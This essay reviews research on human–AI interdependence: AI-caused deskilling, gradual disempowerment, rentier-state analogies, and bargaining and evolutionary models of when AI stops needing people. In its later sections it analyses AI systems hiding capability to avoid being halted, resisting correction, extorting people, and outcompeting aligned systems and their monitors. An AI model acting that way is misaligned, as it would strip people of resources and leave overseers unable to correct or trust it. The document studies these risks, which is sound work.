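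Several experiments have found that learners perform worse after using AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes one in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some with unrestricted access to a tutor based on the language model GPT-4. The students with this tutor had practice grades 48% higher than those without it, but scored 17% lower in an exam taken without AI. A version of the tutor that guided students largely avoided the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). The same paper reports that programmers who had AI while learning an unfamiliar software library ended up knowing it less well.

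People can do worse on their own after only minutes of AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems, and gave some of them an AI assistant that already had the answers. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had started with the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked without it.

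That gap was probably too large, because the team excluded people who had solved too few practice problems, and weak participants could pass that test by copying from the AI. In a second experiment with 585 participants, they used a test beforehand to exclude people instead. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, but it remained significant. The groups no longer differed significantly in how often they skipped problems. The result depended heavily on how people said they had used the AI:

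| Group | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI but did not use it | 89% | 7% |
| Used it for hints | 76% | 5% |
| Used it mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |

People chose how to use the AI, so these differences may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. Those who ignored it did better than those who never had it, and ignoring it is very unlikely to have improved their fractions skills. The overall gap is more reliable because it compares randomly assigned groups, but it may reflect missed practice more than lost skill. Annoyance may also have contributed, since participants earned the same however many problems they solved.

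Experts may lose a skill they already have, which is different from never learning it. The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out possible growths. In procedures done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

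The cause is uncertain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that two related measures did not fall significantly. A later Norwegian trial, reported by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards.

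The AI had not helped those experienced doctors, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. Less experienced doctors found growths in 31.9% of procedures before they had AI and 39.5% with it. After it was gone, their rate fell to 36.3%. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but once they adjusted for differences between patients, this rate was no better than before the doctors had AI.

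Outside medicine, the evidence is also mixed. In a puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. This could be because weaker solvers asked for help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and distinguished programmers who use AI in place of practice from those who use it alongside practice. The two groups can produce equally good work with AI even when they have learned different amounts.

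None of this shows how much skill people are losing in ordinary life. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and that records of AI use, which cover millions of people, do not show what they learn. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes introducing AI to teams at random and planting errors for people to find without it. The results would also matter to AI developers, because people who can no longer check an AI's work are less useful as evaluators.

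There is little evidence that people are ceasing to need AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* provides the closest example, in which customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gain when their AI system was down. They had presumably learned from it. But they only needed less help with one job, and they went back to using the AI. The available studies suggest that people's need for AI is steady or rising, while AI's need for some kinds of human work is falling. The more pressing question is therefore what happens to people if AI comes to need them much less.

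### Institutions that no longer rely on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system setting out to take it. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. An institution that badly neglected the people it relied on would weaken itself.

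This second source of influence resembles the partner fidelity feedback that keeps some symbionts helpful. If AI can do the work, the feedback weakens, because firms could prosper without employees and states without taxpayers. Both could then pay less attention to what people want. Formal controls might weaken as well, because people who have lost economic power find it harder to vote or bargain effectively. In *Position*, a conference version of the argument, Kulveit and colleagues describe how losses in one area could deepen losses in another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn affect the economy. They think the result could be irreversible.

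The argument requires institutions to gain more by replacing people than by keeping them at each of many small steps, but it does not require AI to do everything. It is a forecast, and nobody has yet shown that institutions have begun to neglect people because AI has replaced them.

### The comparison with oil states

States that rely on revenue from oil or minerals, which economists call rentier states, offer some evidence about governments that do not depend on their citizens' work. A government funded by taxes gains from schools, roads and courts because they make taxpayers more productive, while one funded by oil needs only enough people to extract and ship it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet in 2024 about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. Drago and Laine argue that AI could give governments and companies incentives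 similar to those of rentier states.

Countries with similar resource income can have very different rates of child death. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, 159 of every thousand children died young in 1971 and 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the figure fell by a smaller proportion, from 263 to 109.

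The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences largely to threats of revolt, which can push a ruler to share wealth. On their account, Oman's sultan needed his people's acquiescence even though he did not need their taxes. The parasite *Entamoeba* similarly kept its remnant mitochondrion for one remaining function. Drago and Laine reply that AI could remove a ruler's need for acquiescence too, because surveillance and autonomous weapons would make revolts easier to detect and defeat. They also expect AI to be worse than oil because it will not run out and could replace the officials and soldiers that even an oil state employs.

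Norway prospered from oil without such a threat. It had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and its national fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine think its example is hard to copy. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. In *Institutions and place*, Orihuela (2017) describes a growing consensus that resource wealth has mixed effects and that institutions are central to them.

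Drago and Laine concede that an incentive does not guarantee an outcome, though they think incentives usually determine outcomes in the long run. They suggest tracking the change by the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If AI companies alone supplied a share like the one oil supplies in Norway (30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%), governments would rely on people much less. But a high share would not by itself show that people were being harmed, since Norway gets 30% of its revenue from oil without that harm.

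### Replies to the argument

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that wages could disappear but doubts that people as a whole would lose power. People own nearly all capital, so the income from AI would go to them, and they could have AI invest it. By choosing what to buy, they would also decide which cultural products succeed. Davidson sees no clear reason why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control, especially if honest AI advisers warned them.

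Davidson's main exception is misalignment, in which AI systems pursue things people do not want. Without misalignment, he guesses that everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

This reply defends the owners better than it defends everyone else. Davidson himself says only a small fraction of people would own much capital. The rest would still have lost the work that made them useful to those in power, whether people or machines. Even owners would be more exposed than they are now. Someone who loses her savings can usually earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to keep protecting those investments.

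Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe losses that reinforce each other, but people who see themselves losing influence may organise, strike or elect governments that restrict AI. Jedlička compares a new technology to an open door that people can choose not to go through. Humans differ from fungi in this respect, because fungi cannot organise politically to obtain more carbon. Human resistance might still fail, and Jedlička expects the conflict itself to be very disruptive. Resistance may also work best early on, while important work still depends on people and a strike can stop it.

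### How far the biological comparison holds

It is harder to tell whether an AI system is a parasite than whether a fungus is. Hu-Bolz and Stovold tried to express the question mathematically by simulating a person, an AI system and the person's surroundings. Each had two possible states. The person, for example, knew a task either well or poorly. At each step, the chance that one of them would change state depended on the others, and the researchers chose how strongly. The simulated person learned by trial and error which prompts brought the best reward.

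Hu-Bolz and Stovold then measured how well one side's past behaviour predicted what the other would do next. They called the relationship parasitic under one group of model settings, where the person strongly influenced the AI but learned almost nothing from it. This imbalance is not surprising, because they had chosen settings in which the AI barely affected the person. They acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the model with real data.

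A more basic problem with calling this parasitism is that a one-way flow of information can be harmless. A plant loses the carbon it gives to a fungus, but a person who tells a chatbot something still knows it. The simulation also did not compare the person with someone who had no AI. The experiment with fraction problems comes closer to a biological test because it included such people. Compared with them, people who used the AI did better while they had it and were worse off once it was gone.

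*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) draws on biology to propose how people and AI should live together. Chakraborty calls the goal "conditional mutualism under governance", in which each side benefits and develops while institutions keep the arrangement fair and reversible. In simulations, moderate governance led to stable coexistence. Too little or too much could lead to domination, restricted development, or an arrangement that brought small benefits but was hard to leave. These results follow from Chakraborty's equations and don't establish how much regulation would be too much in practice. The emphasis on reversibility is still useful, because several of the biological partnerships were slow to recover after the original conditions returned.

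The comparison also assumes two distinct partners. In 2025, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI might instead become a new evolutionary individual, a combined unit on which natural selection acts as a whole, though they present the idea as speculative. The bacteria that became mitochondria went through such a change when their reproduction became tied to their host's. Human reproduction and the copying of AI models are not yet tied in this way. People have children without AI, and developers copy a model regardless of how many children its users have.

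The two sides are also less separate than a plant and a fungus, because people currently own the AI. When a company replaces its staff with software, some people gain and others lose, and treating "humans" as a single partner hides that. It is also unclear what would count as a benefit to an AI system. More copies might be the nearest equivalent to biological fitness, but developers retire even widely used models when they have better ones.

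In *The selfish machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI development to domestication. Farmers bred animals for traits such as docility, and developers likewise choose which systems to keep and copy. Competition among AI systems therefore need not favour selfishness the way competition in the wild often does. The comparison fits the present arrangement, in which people are the host and control their partner's reproduction, as farmers did with mules. It is less reassuring about an AI-based economy that sustains people, because people would no longer do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

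## A bargaining model of AI that stops needing humans

An AI-based economy could support everyone and still leave people worse off than they were before AI. Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses bargaining theory to work out when that would happen. Mohseni argues that mutualism with AI works for people only while they have leverage, either because the AI needs what they supply or because they can cause it losses that are large compared with what it can produce. Once they lose that leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. His argument qualifies the view, which some economists, legal scholars and heads of AI companies have suggested, that people will do well alongside advanced AI because each side will need the other.

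### The two sides and their payoffs

In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. This is their no-interaction baseline. AI raises s, so humans can match their old payoff with a smaller share, 1/s. If s is 4, they need a quarter of the resources.

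The AI's output towards its own goal is κ(1 − x) if humans get enough to keep supplying their work, and only θκ(1 − x) if they do not.

- κ is the AI's capability, meaning how much it can produce from one unit of resources.
- θ is its independence, from 0 to 1. An AI with θ = 0.5 is half as productive without human cooperation.
- x̄ is the share that humans need to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure.

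The AI's payoff also depends on its alignment, α, which is the weight it puts on the human payoff:

(1 − α) × goal output + α × human payoff.

An AI with α = 0 gives people resources only in exchange for what they supply. "Care" here describes how the AI behaves, and Mohseni makes no claim about its internal states.

The AI's baseline is what it could achieve with all the resources and no human help. Mohseni calls the relationship an exchange mutualism if it would benefit both sides even with α = 0, and a care mutualism if it depends on the AI's alignment.

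### Why a peaceful deal can leave people worse off

People deciding whether to accept an offer compare it with what they would get if bargaining failed, which is called their disagreement point. In the model, humans lose a fraction δ of their old payoff if bargaining fails. An AI could cause this loss without a war, by outbidding people for land and energy. If δ is 0.5, humans get 0.32 when bargaining fails, so they gain by accepting anything above 0.32, even though they had 0.63 before AI.

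How the two sides divide the gains depends on the AI's bargaining power, p. This covers advantages such as patience and speed that the other quantities leave out. The agreed share is the one that maximizes

(human gain)^(1 − p) × (AI gain)^p,

where each gain is the improvement over that side's disagreement point.

Suppose that s is 4, δ is 0.5, and the AI does not care about people and is half as productive without them. Sustaining human work takes 5% of the resources, and conflict would cost the AI nothing beyond the loss of human help. The formulas then give these agreements:

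| AI's bargaining power | Human share | Human payoff (0.63 before AI) | AI's output as a fraction of κ (0.50 without humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 26% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0.85 | 15% | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Close to 1 | 9.5% | 0.32 | 0.91 |

Neither side would do better by refusing any of these deals. Yet in the last two rows, humans are worse off than they were before AI, even though the AI would be half as productive without them. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power pays people only enough to keep them working or to stop them from walking away, whichever is more.

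Mohseni also simulated a transition in which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rose together, along with the cost of conflict for humans. With s at 3, a deal that benefited both sides remained possible until θ reached 0.67. But exchange mutualism ended at a θ of about 0.34, because the AI was by then strong enough to get better terms.

### When exchange is enough

An AI that does not care about people produces κ(1 − x) with their cooperation and κθ without it. It gains from a deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will give humans less than 1 − θ of the resources. That amount has to cover both the share that sustains human work, x̄, and the share that gives humans their old payoff, which Mohseni calls x_h. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

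θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

When s is 4, x_h is 0.25. If sustaining human work takes no more than that share, exchange can be enough only while the AI's independence is below 0.75. At an independence of 0.7, the AI could give people up to 30% of the resources and still gain. At 0.8, it could give them at most 20%, which would provide them a payoff of 0.55.

The plant in the model by Grasso and colleagues faced the same limit on what it could give its fungus. But that fungus could not grow at all on its own, so anything it received was an improvement. People could live without AI, so if AI gives them only a little, they may be worse off than before.

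The condition for exchange does not depend on the AI's capability. An AI that becomes ten times as capable produces ten times as much with human help and ten times as much without it, so human help is still worth the same fraction of its output. Exchange ends when the AI becomes independent of people. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI still relies on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is.

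People also have leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails. Let γ be the damage as a fraction of κ. An AI that does not care about people will then leave them above their old payoff only if 1 − θ + γ is greater than the share they need. If s is 4 and the AI is fully independent, people must be able to destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce. The same damage is a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output, falling from 30% to 3% if capability rises tenfold. An arrangement that rested only on such threats would not be a mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no humans.

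### How much a fully independent AI would have to care

An AI with θ = 1 gains nothing from human work. Leaving humans the share x_h costs it κx_h of output and gives them their old payoff of 0.63. It will accept this only if 0.63α is greater than (1 − α)κx_h. Rearranging gives a minimum alignment:

α > κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63).

This minimum applies however the two sides bargain. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it chooses the division that suits it best, and the alignment required is somewhat higher. The values for s = 4 are:

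| Capability (κ) | Minimum alignment under any bargaining rule | Alignment required if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These values depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs. If someone measured goal output in units ten times as large, the AI with a capability of 100 would have a capability of 10, and its minimum alignment would be 0.80. So 0.98 does not mean that an AI must be "98% aligned" in any everyday sense. But in any fixed units, the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows, provided the AI's goal is insatiable. Mohseni calls a goal insatiable if extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI, without limit, relative to their value to people.

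Training might also teach an AI to care about something measurable that only partly tracks how well people are doing. If an AI has α = 0.9 but its measure captures only half of any change in the human payoff, it would bargain as if α were about 0.82.

### Promises that a stronger AI may not keep

People might accept a transition to independent AI if they could be sure of good terms afterwards. Mohseni examines this with a model that has two rounds of bargaining. After the first, humans can halt the transition and keep the current deal. If they continue, the AI becomes stronger and the two sides bargain again.

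Humans halt if they expect the second deal to be worse for them than the first. They may do so even when some later division would leave both sides better off. A binding promise of that division would solve the problem, but an AI that expects to become much stronger cannot easily make a promise that people should believe.

In Mohseni's numerical example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100. Its alignment (α) is the same in both rounds, while its later independence and bargaining power vary across cases. With no alignment, humans made a wasteful halt in 65% of cases. At α = 0.8 the share rose to 86%, because the first deal was already so good for people that they had more to lose. The share fell to 43% at α = 0.99 and to zero at 0.998 and above. In this example, an AI that cares somewhat about people can make a mutually beneficial transition harder to reach than an AI that doesn't care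 at all.

Mohseni concludes that people should build ways to bind AI to future terms while they can still halt the transition. These would have to keep working even if the AI eventually became able to outwit whoever enforces them. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned one could have reason to hide its capability.

### Selection among AI systems

Even if developers built an AI that cared enough, less caring versions might replace it. Suppose aligned AI systems leave a quarter of their resources to people, misaligned ones leave nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. The misaligned systems will outgrow the aligned ones unless sanctions take at least a quarter of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems, they have to take half of the resources of each one they catch. If they catch fewer than a quarter,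 even taking everything from those systems is not enough.

A sanction here is any loss that misalignment brings, including a developer retiring a model or customers leaving it. This resembles a legume withholding resources from a poor strain of rhizobia, except that the monitors could be AI systems. If the monitors come from the population they watch, detection gets worse as misaligned systems spread. Suppose they catch half of the misaligned systems when such systems are rare, and take 80% of what each caught system has. Misaligned systems then die out if they start below 37.5% of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

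One very well-aligned AI does not solve the problem, because it gives away resources that its rivals keep and so controls a shrinking share of the economy. In the simulated transition, the average human payoff fell below its old level three-quarters of the way through when the mix of AI systems stayed fixed, but only 29% of the way through with fast selection.

These results assume that AI systems which keep more resources spread faster. Currently, developers decide which models to copy, and they can favour models that give more to people. The assumption becomes more plausible if AI systems come to control the resources used to copy them.

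### Who has the leverage

An AI can depend heavily on human work without paying any particular person well. Suppose it needs technicians and can hire them from any of several identical groups. If one group asks for more than it would get if bargaining failed, another can offer to do the work for less. The price falls until the group that gets the work does no better than if bargaining had failed. That group is then worse off than it was before AI. People benefit from the AI's dependence only if they control something the AI cannot get elsewhere, or if all the suppliers act together.

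In one computed example, 5% of people control an input that the AI needs, such as computing. They stay above their old payoff without any alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. For everyone else to stay above theirs, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when its independence is 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If they matched the 5% on both, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. One reason to expect them to have less bargaining power is that they are easy to replace.

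Proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres can preserve human leverage, but only for the people who hold the controls. How well everyone else fares then depends on how much the people in control care about them.

Competition between AI systems to hire people would help more, because it could raise the human share to as much as 1 − θ. But that limit still falls to zero as the AI systems become fully independent.

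### Comparative advantage

Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), gives a reason to doubt that it will ever become fully independent. Even if AI is better than people at every task, computing power will be limited, so it will be more profitable to use AI for the tasks where that power is worth most and leave the rest to people.

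Smith's 2026 repost of the essay illustrates this with a medical appointment. With a certain amount of computing power, an AI doctor could produce $1,000 of value in an hour, while a human doctor would produce $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. It is therefore best for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient. The human has a comparative advantage in medicine because the other work the human gives up to do it is worth less than the engineering the AI would give up.

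In this example, the human adds $200 to a total of $2,200, or about 9%. If the whole economy were like this, the AI's independence would be about 0.91, and exchange could keep people at their old payoff only if they needed less than about 9% of the resources. Comparative advantage ensures that human work has some value, but does not guarantee that this value is enough to maintain the old payoff. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle also does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. Pay could fall below subsistence, according to *On comparative advantage and AGI*.

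Smith also describes an exception, which arises because people need energy and land to live, but not computing power. If more energy were all it took to make more computing power, it could be profitable to starve people to run more AI. Smith doubts that energy will be the only limit, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. Even so, the repost uses the argument to support limiting how much land and energy data centres can use.

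If Smith is right that a separate limit on computing will last, Mohseni's forecast that exchange must eventually fail is wrong. The condition for exchange still holds, as does the finding that people whose work is valuable can get a bad deal.

### Legal rights for AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, to reduce the risk of conflict with humans. In its model, humans and a misaligned AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

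Enforceable contracts would let the two sides make many small trades, and future trade could become worth more than a successful attack. Peace would then be stable as long as each side expected the other to keep it. If either side lost that confidence, both could still attack.

Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights do little good once people have nothing to offer. In their example, an AI that wants to find prime numbers may hire people to maintain its servers if it is short of computing power. But if it is short of energy, it will do the work itself, because feeding people uses energy too. Still, they think trade could stay worthwhile long after AI surpasses people at every task.

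They also suggest ways to make human leverage last. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, or from getting better at jobs that people still do best. People could prepare an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips, which would raise γ in Mohseni's model.

Even if war is avoided, people could end up with less than they had before AI. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting and should refuse a peace that offers less. With s at 4, a 40% share would leave people well above their old payoff. But if people had only a 10% chance of winning, they could expect 8% from a war. They might then accept 10% in a peaceful deal, for a payoff of 0.33, about half of what they had before AI.

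If Salib and Goldstein are right, people will keep some leverage for much longer than Mohseni's simulated transition implies. This would give people more time to make AI care about them, but they would still need to do so if their leverage eventually ends. Laws could still protect people after that, but only if enforced. Mohseni argues that enforcement would come from another AI that cares about people or from a constraint built into the AI itself, and both are forms of alignment.

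### Little reason to harm people

In a discussion of his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. People today rarely see hunter-gatherers as an obstacle to their plans, because hunter-gatherers control so little. AI could come to harm humans more easily but have less to gain from it. Barnett expects humans to end up no worse off than if AI had never existed, perhaps in a comfortable retirement, because AI would make the economy much more productive.

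Wild animals are a less reassuring comparison, since people destroy their habitats without meaning to harm them. Barnett expects humans to fare better because they can negotiate and trade, and might enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also adopt rules that protect weaker parties, since a stronger AI could later overtake any of these systems.

Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett, doubts that such rules would hold among AI systems that followed them only out of self-interest. He also points out that a negotiated peace can amount to extortion. An AI that could profit from starting a pandemic might agree not to start one if people paid it. Both sides would prefer that deal to a pandemic, but people would be paying to keep something they already had. Barnett replies that people could still be better off overall, because AI would have created so much wealth.

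Their disagreement is largely about δ, the loss to humans if bargaining fails. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, δ is zero and people keep their old payoff. Mohseni accepts this. Exchange mutualism would still end, because the AI would gain nothing from people, but this would not harm them. The prediction that people become poorer depends on the AI wanting resources that they use.

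### Cheap human needs and limited goals

Economic growth could greatly reduce the share of resources needed to support people. If s rose to 40, they would need only 2.5% of the resources to match their old payoff. If sustaining their work took no more than this, exchange could be enough until the AI's independence reached 0.975.

Growth also reduces the alignment needed once the AI is fully independent. In the earlier example, raising capability from 10 to 100 raised the minimum alignment from 0.80 to 0.98. But if human productivity also rises tenfold, from 4 to 40, the minimum stays at 0.80, and the claim that alignment must become nearly perfect no longer holds. An independent AI would still have to care somewhat about people, because an AI that didn't care at all would lose output by leaving them even 2.5%. American farmers also grew richer, but that gave them no reason to keep horses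 they no longer used.

Human productivity may not keep pace with AI, because technology can only partly reduce the land, food and energy a person needs. An AI with an open-ended goal could always use more resources.

The AI's goal might be limited instead. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of parameter values twice, first with a goal whose value to the AI grew with capability and then with one whose value did not. About 42% of the combinations required an alignment of at least 0.9 in the first test, and none did in the second. Exchange mutualism occurred in 37% of the combinations in both tests. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose to test and are not probabilities.

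If AI goals are satiable, alignment therefore doesn't need to be near-perfect, but the limit on exchange is unchanged. Selection could also make satiable goals hard to preserve, since an AI that stops acquiring resources once it has enough would grow more slowly than one that continues.

People may want to be able to correct an AI as well as live comfortably, and even an AI with a limited goal has a reason to resist correction. It has to care more about people to accept more effective oversight. Suppose that people put half the weight of their payoff on control, and that no increase in consumption would make up for losing all of it. Suppose also that the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and would achieve its goal completely unless corrected. If full control gave people a 50% chance of correcting the AI, it would need an alignment of at least 0.5 to let them keep that control. If they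 were certain to correct it, the minimum would rise to 0.67.

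## An evolutionary model of AI that can restore itself

Mohseni chose how much the AI in his model cares about people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when competition among AI systems would favour behaviour that benefits people, even if none of the systems care about them. In their model, helping people works as insurance, because AI systems that help are more likely to be rescued when something goes wrong. The insurance loses its value as AI systems become able to rescue themselves.

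The writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them. Lo and Zhao find that dependence is not enough to ensure this. If an AI system makes people healthier or richer, they can support AI better, but they may give that support equally to AI systems that did nothing for them. In that case, the helpful system has given something up to benefit its rivals.

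### Shared failures and human help

The model follows competing AI lineages. A lineage is a set of AI instances with the same tendencies, such as a family of models from one developer. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power. Lineages pass on their tendencies from one cycle of training and deployment to the next. Lo and Zhao assume that each cycle lasts three months to a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 cycles.

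The instances in a lineage share software, data and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop all of them. After such a shock, an instance continues only if people restore it or the lineage can restore itself. In every cycle, an instance is either aligned, which here means it spends some of its resources on a service to people, or self-directed, which means it spends all of them on replication.

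- p is the probability of a shock in any one cycle.
- c is the cost of alignment, as a share of an instance's resources in a normal cycle.
- f is the share of a lineage's instances that are aligned.
- s is targeting accuracy, the probability that people help an aligned instance. They help a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
- r is 2s − 1, the difference between those two probabilities. It is 0 if people help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.
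- h_H is human restoration capacity, the number of successors that an instance gains if people restore it after a shock.
- h_A is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, the number of successors that each instance has after a shock without human help.
- m is the number of successors that a self-directed instance has in a normal cycle.

Some of these letters had other meanings in Mohseni's model. The average number of successors is then:

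| | After a shock | In a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | s × h_H + h_A | m × (1 − c) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m |

Aligned instances do worse in normal cycles and better after shocks.

### Why a mixture grows fastest

Growth compounds, so one disaster can undo many good cycles. Suppose one shock occurs in 50 cycles, alignment reduces growth by 10%, people restore only aligned instances, and the lineage cannot restore itself. Each restored instance has one successor. The last column compares a lineage's final size with the size a wholly self-directed lineage would have reached just before the shock.

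| Aligned share | Growth in a normal cycle, relative to a self-directed lineage | Share restored after the shock | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 5% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 98% | 20% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 0.6% |

The lineage with 20% aligned instances ends up largest. Biologists call this kind of mix bet-hedging. Similarly, some desert plants have only some of their seeds sprout in any one year, so a drought cannot kill them all.

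Lo and Zhao derive the share that natural selection favours when people help only after shocks and give no other rewards. Provided that s is above 0.5, it is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r,

or 0 if the result is negative and 1 if it is above 1. If people help at random, selection favours no alignment.

They call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge, p/c, is the value of alignment as insurance, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the cost of helping. Leakage is the loss of incentive when people restore instances that did nothing for them. Substitution is the loss of incentive when the lineage can restore itself. With p at 0.02 and c at 0.10, the formula gives:

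| Targeting accuracy | Self-restoration as a share of human capacity | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.054 | 0.109 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.134 | 0.20 | 0.054 | 0.146 | 0 |

In the last row, human restoration capacity is still more than seven times the lineage's own, so alignment disappears long before AI stops benefiting from people. In Bever's model of plants and fungi, unhelpful partners also persisted while the plant still needed fungi for most of its phosphorus.

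With these values, even perfect targeting cannot compensate for self-restoration once it reaches about 20% of human capacity. If targeting accuracy is below about 86%, selection favours no alignment even in a lineage that cannot restore itself.

### When self-restoration is the better investment

The table assumes that self-restoration uses no resources. In practice, backups, spare hardware or repair systems would take resources that a lineage could otherwise use to replicate or to help people.

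Let ζ be the restoration capacity that a lineage gains for each unit of normal output it puts into self-restoration. Each unit it puts into alignment instead gains it r × h_H/c through human help. If targeting accuracy is 0.95 (so r = 0.9), alignment takes 10% of normal output (c = 0.10) and h_H is 1, the gain from alignment is 0.9/0.10 = 9. Selection then favours alignment if ζ is below 9 and self-restoration if it is above 9.

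The change is abrupt. With shocks in 2% of cycles, a lineage just below the threshold has about 15% of its instances aligned and gives up about 1.5% of its output as a result. Just above the threshold, it still gives up about 1.5% of its output for protection, but none of that goes to people. A small improvement in repair technology could therefore end behaviour that had long looked stable. Similarly, plant lineages that had both fungi and a substitute tended not to keep both.

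People could delay the switch by targeting their help more accurately or by restoring more for each instance they help. Reducing the burden of alignment would also delay it. But none of these changes stops repair technology from improving.

### When human help is spread too thin

AI can also become less dependent on people without any new technology. If people can provide only a fixed amount of help after a shock, each instance gets less help as the number of instances grows.

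If targeting accuracy is 0.95 and self-restoration starts at 5% of human capacity, the aligned share is about 0.09. Doubling the AI population halves human help per instance, which raises self-restoration to 10% of human capacity and lowers the share to 0.04. The share reaches zero when the population is about 2.7 times its original size.

Whether alignment returns depends on whether AI can keep growing without people. In the model it can if

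p × log(h_A) + (1 − p) × log(m)

is above zero. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, shocks came in 5% of cycles and m was 1.5. When each instance left an average of 0.5 successors after a shock without human help, the AI population grew until alignment disappeared for good. When it left only 0.0003, shocks kept cutting the population back, which made human help plentiful again, and alignment returned each time.

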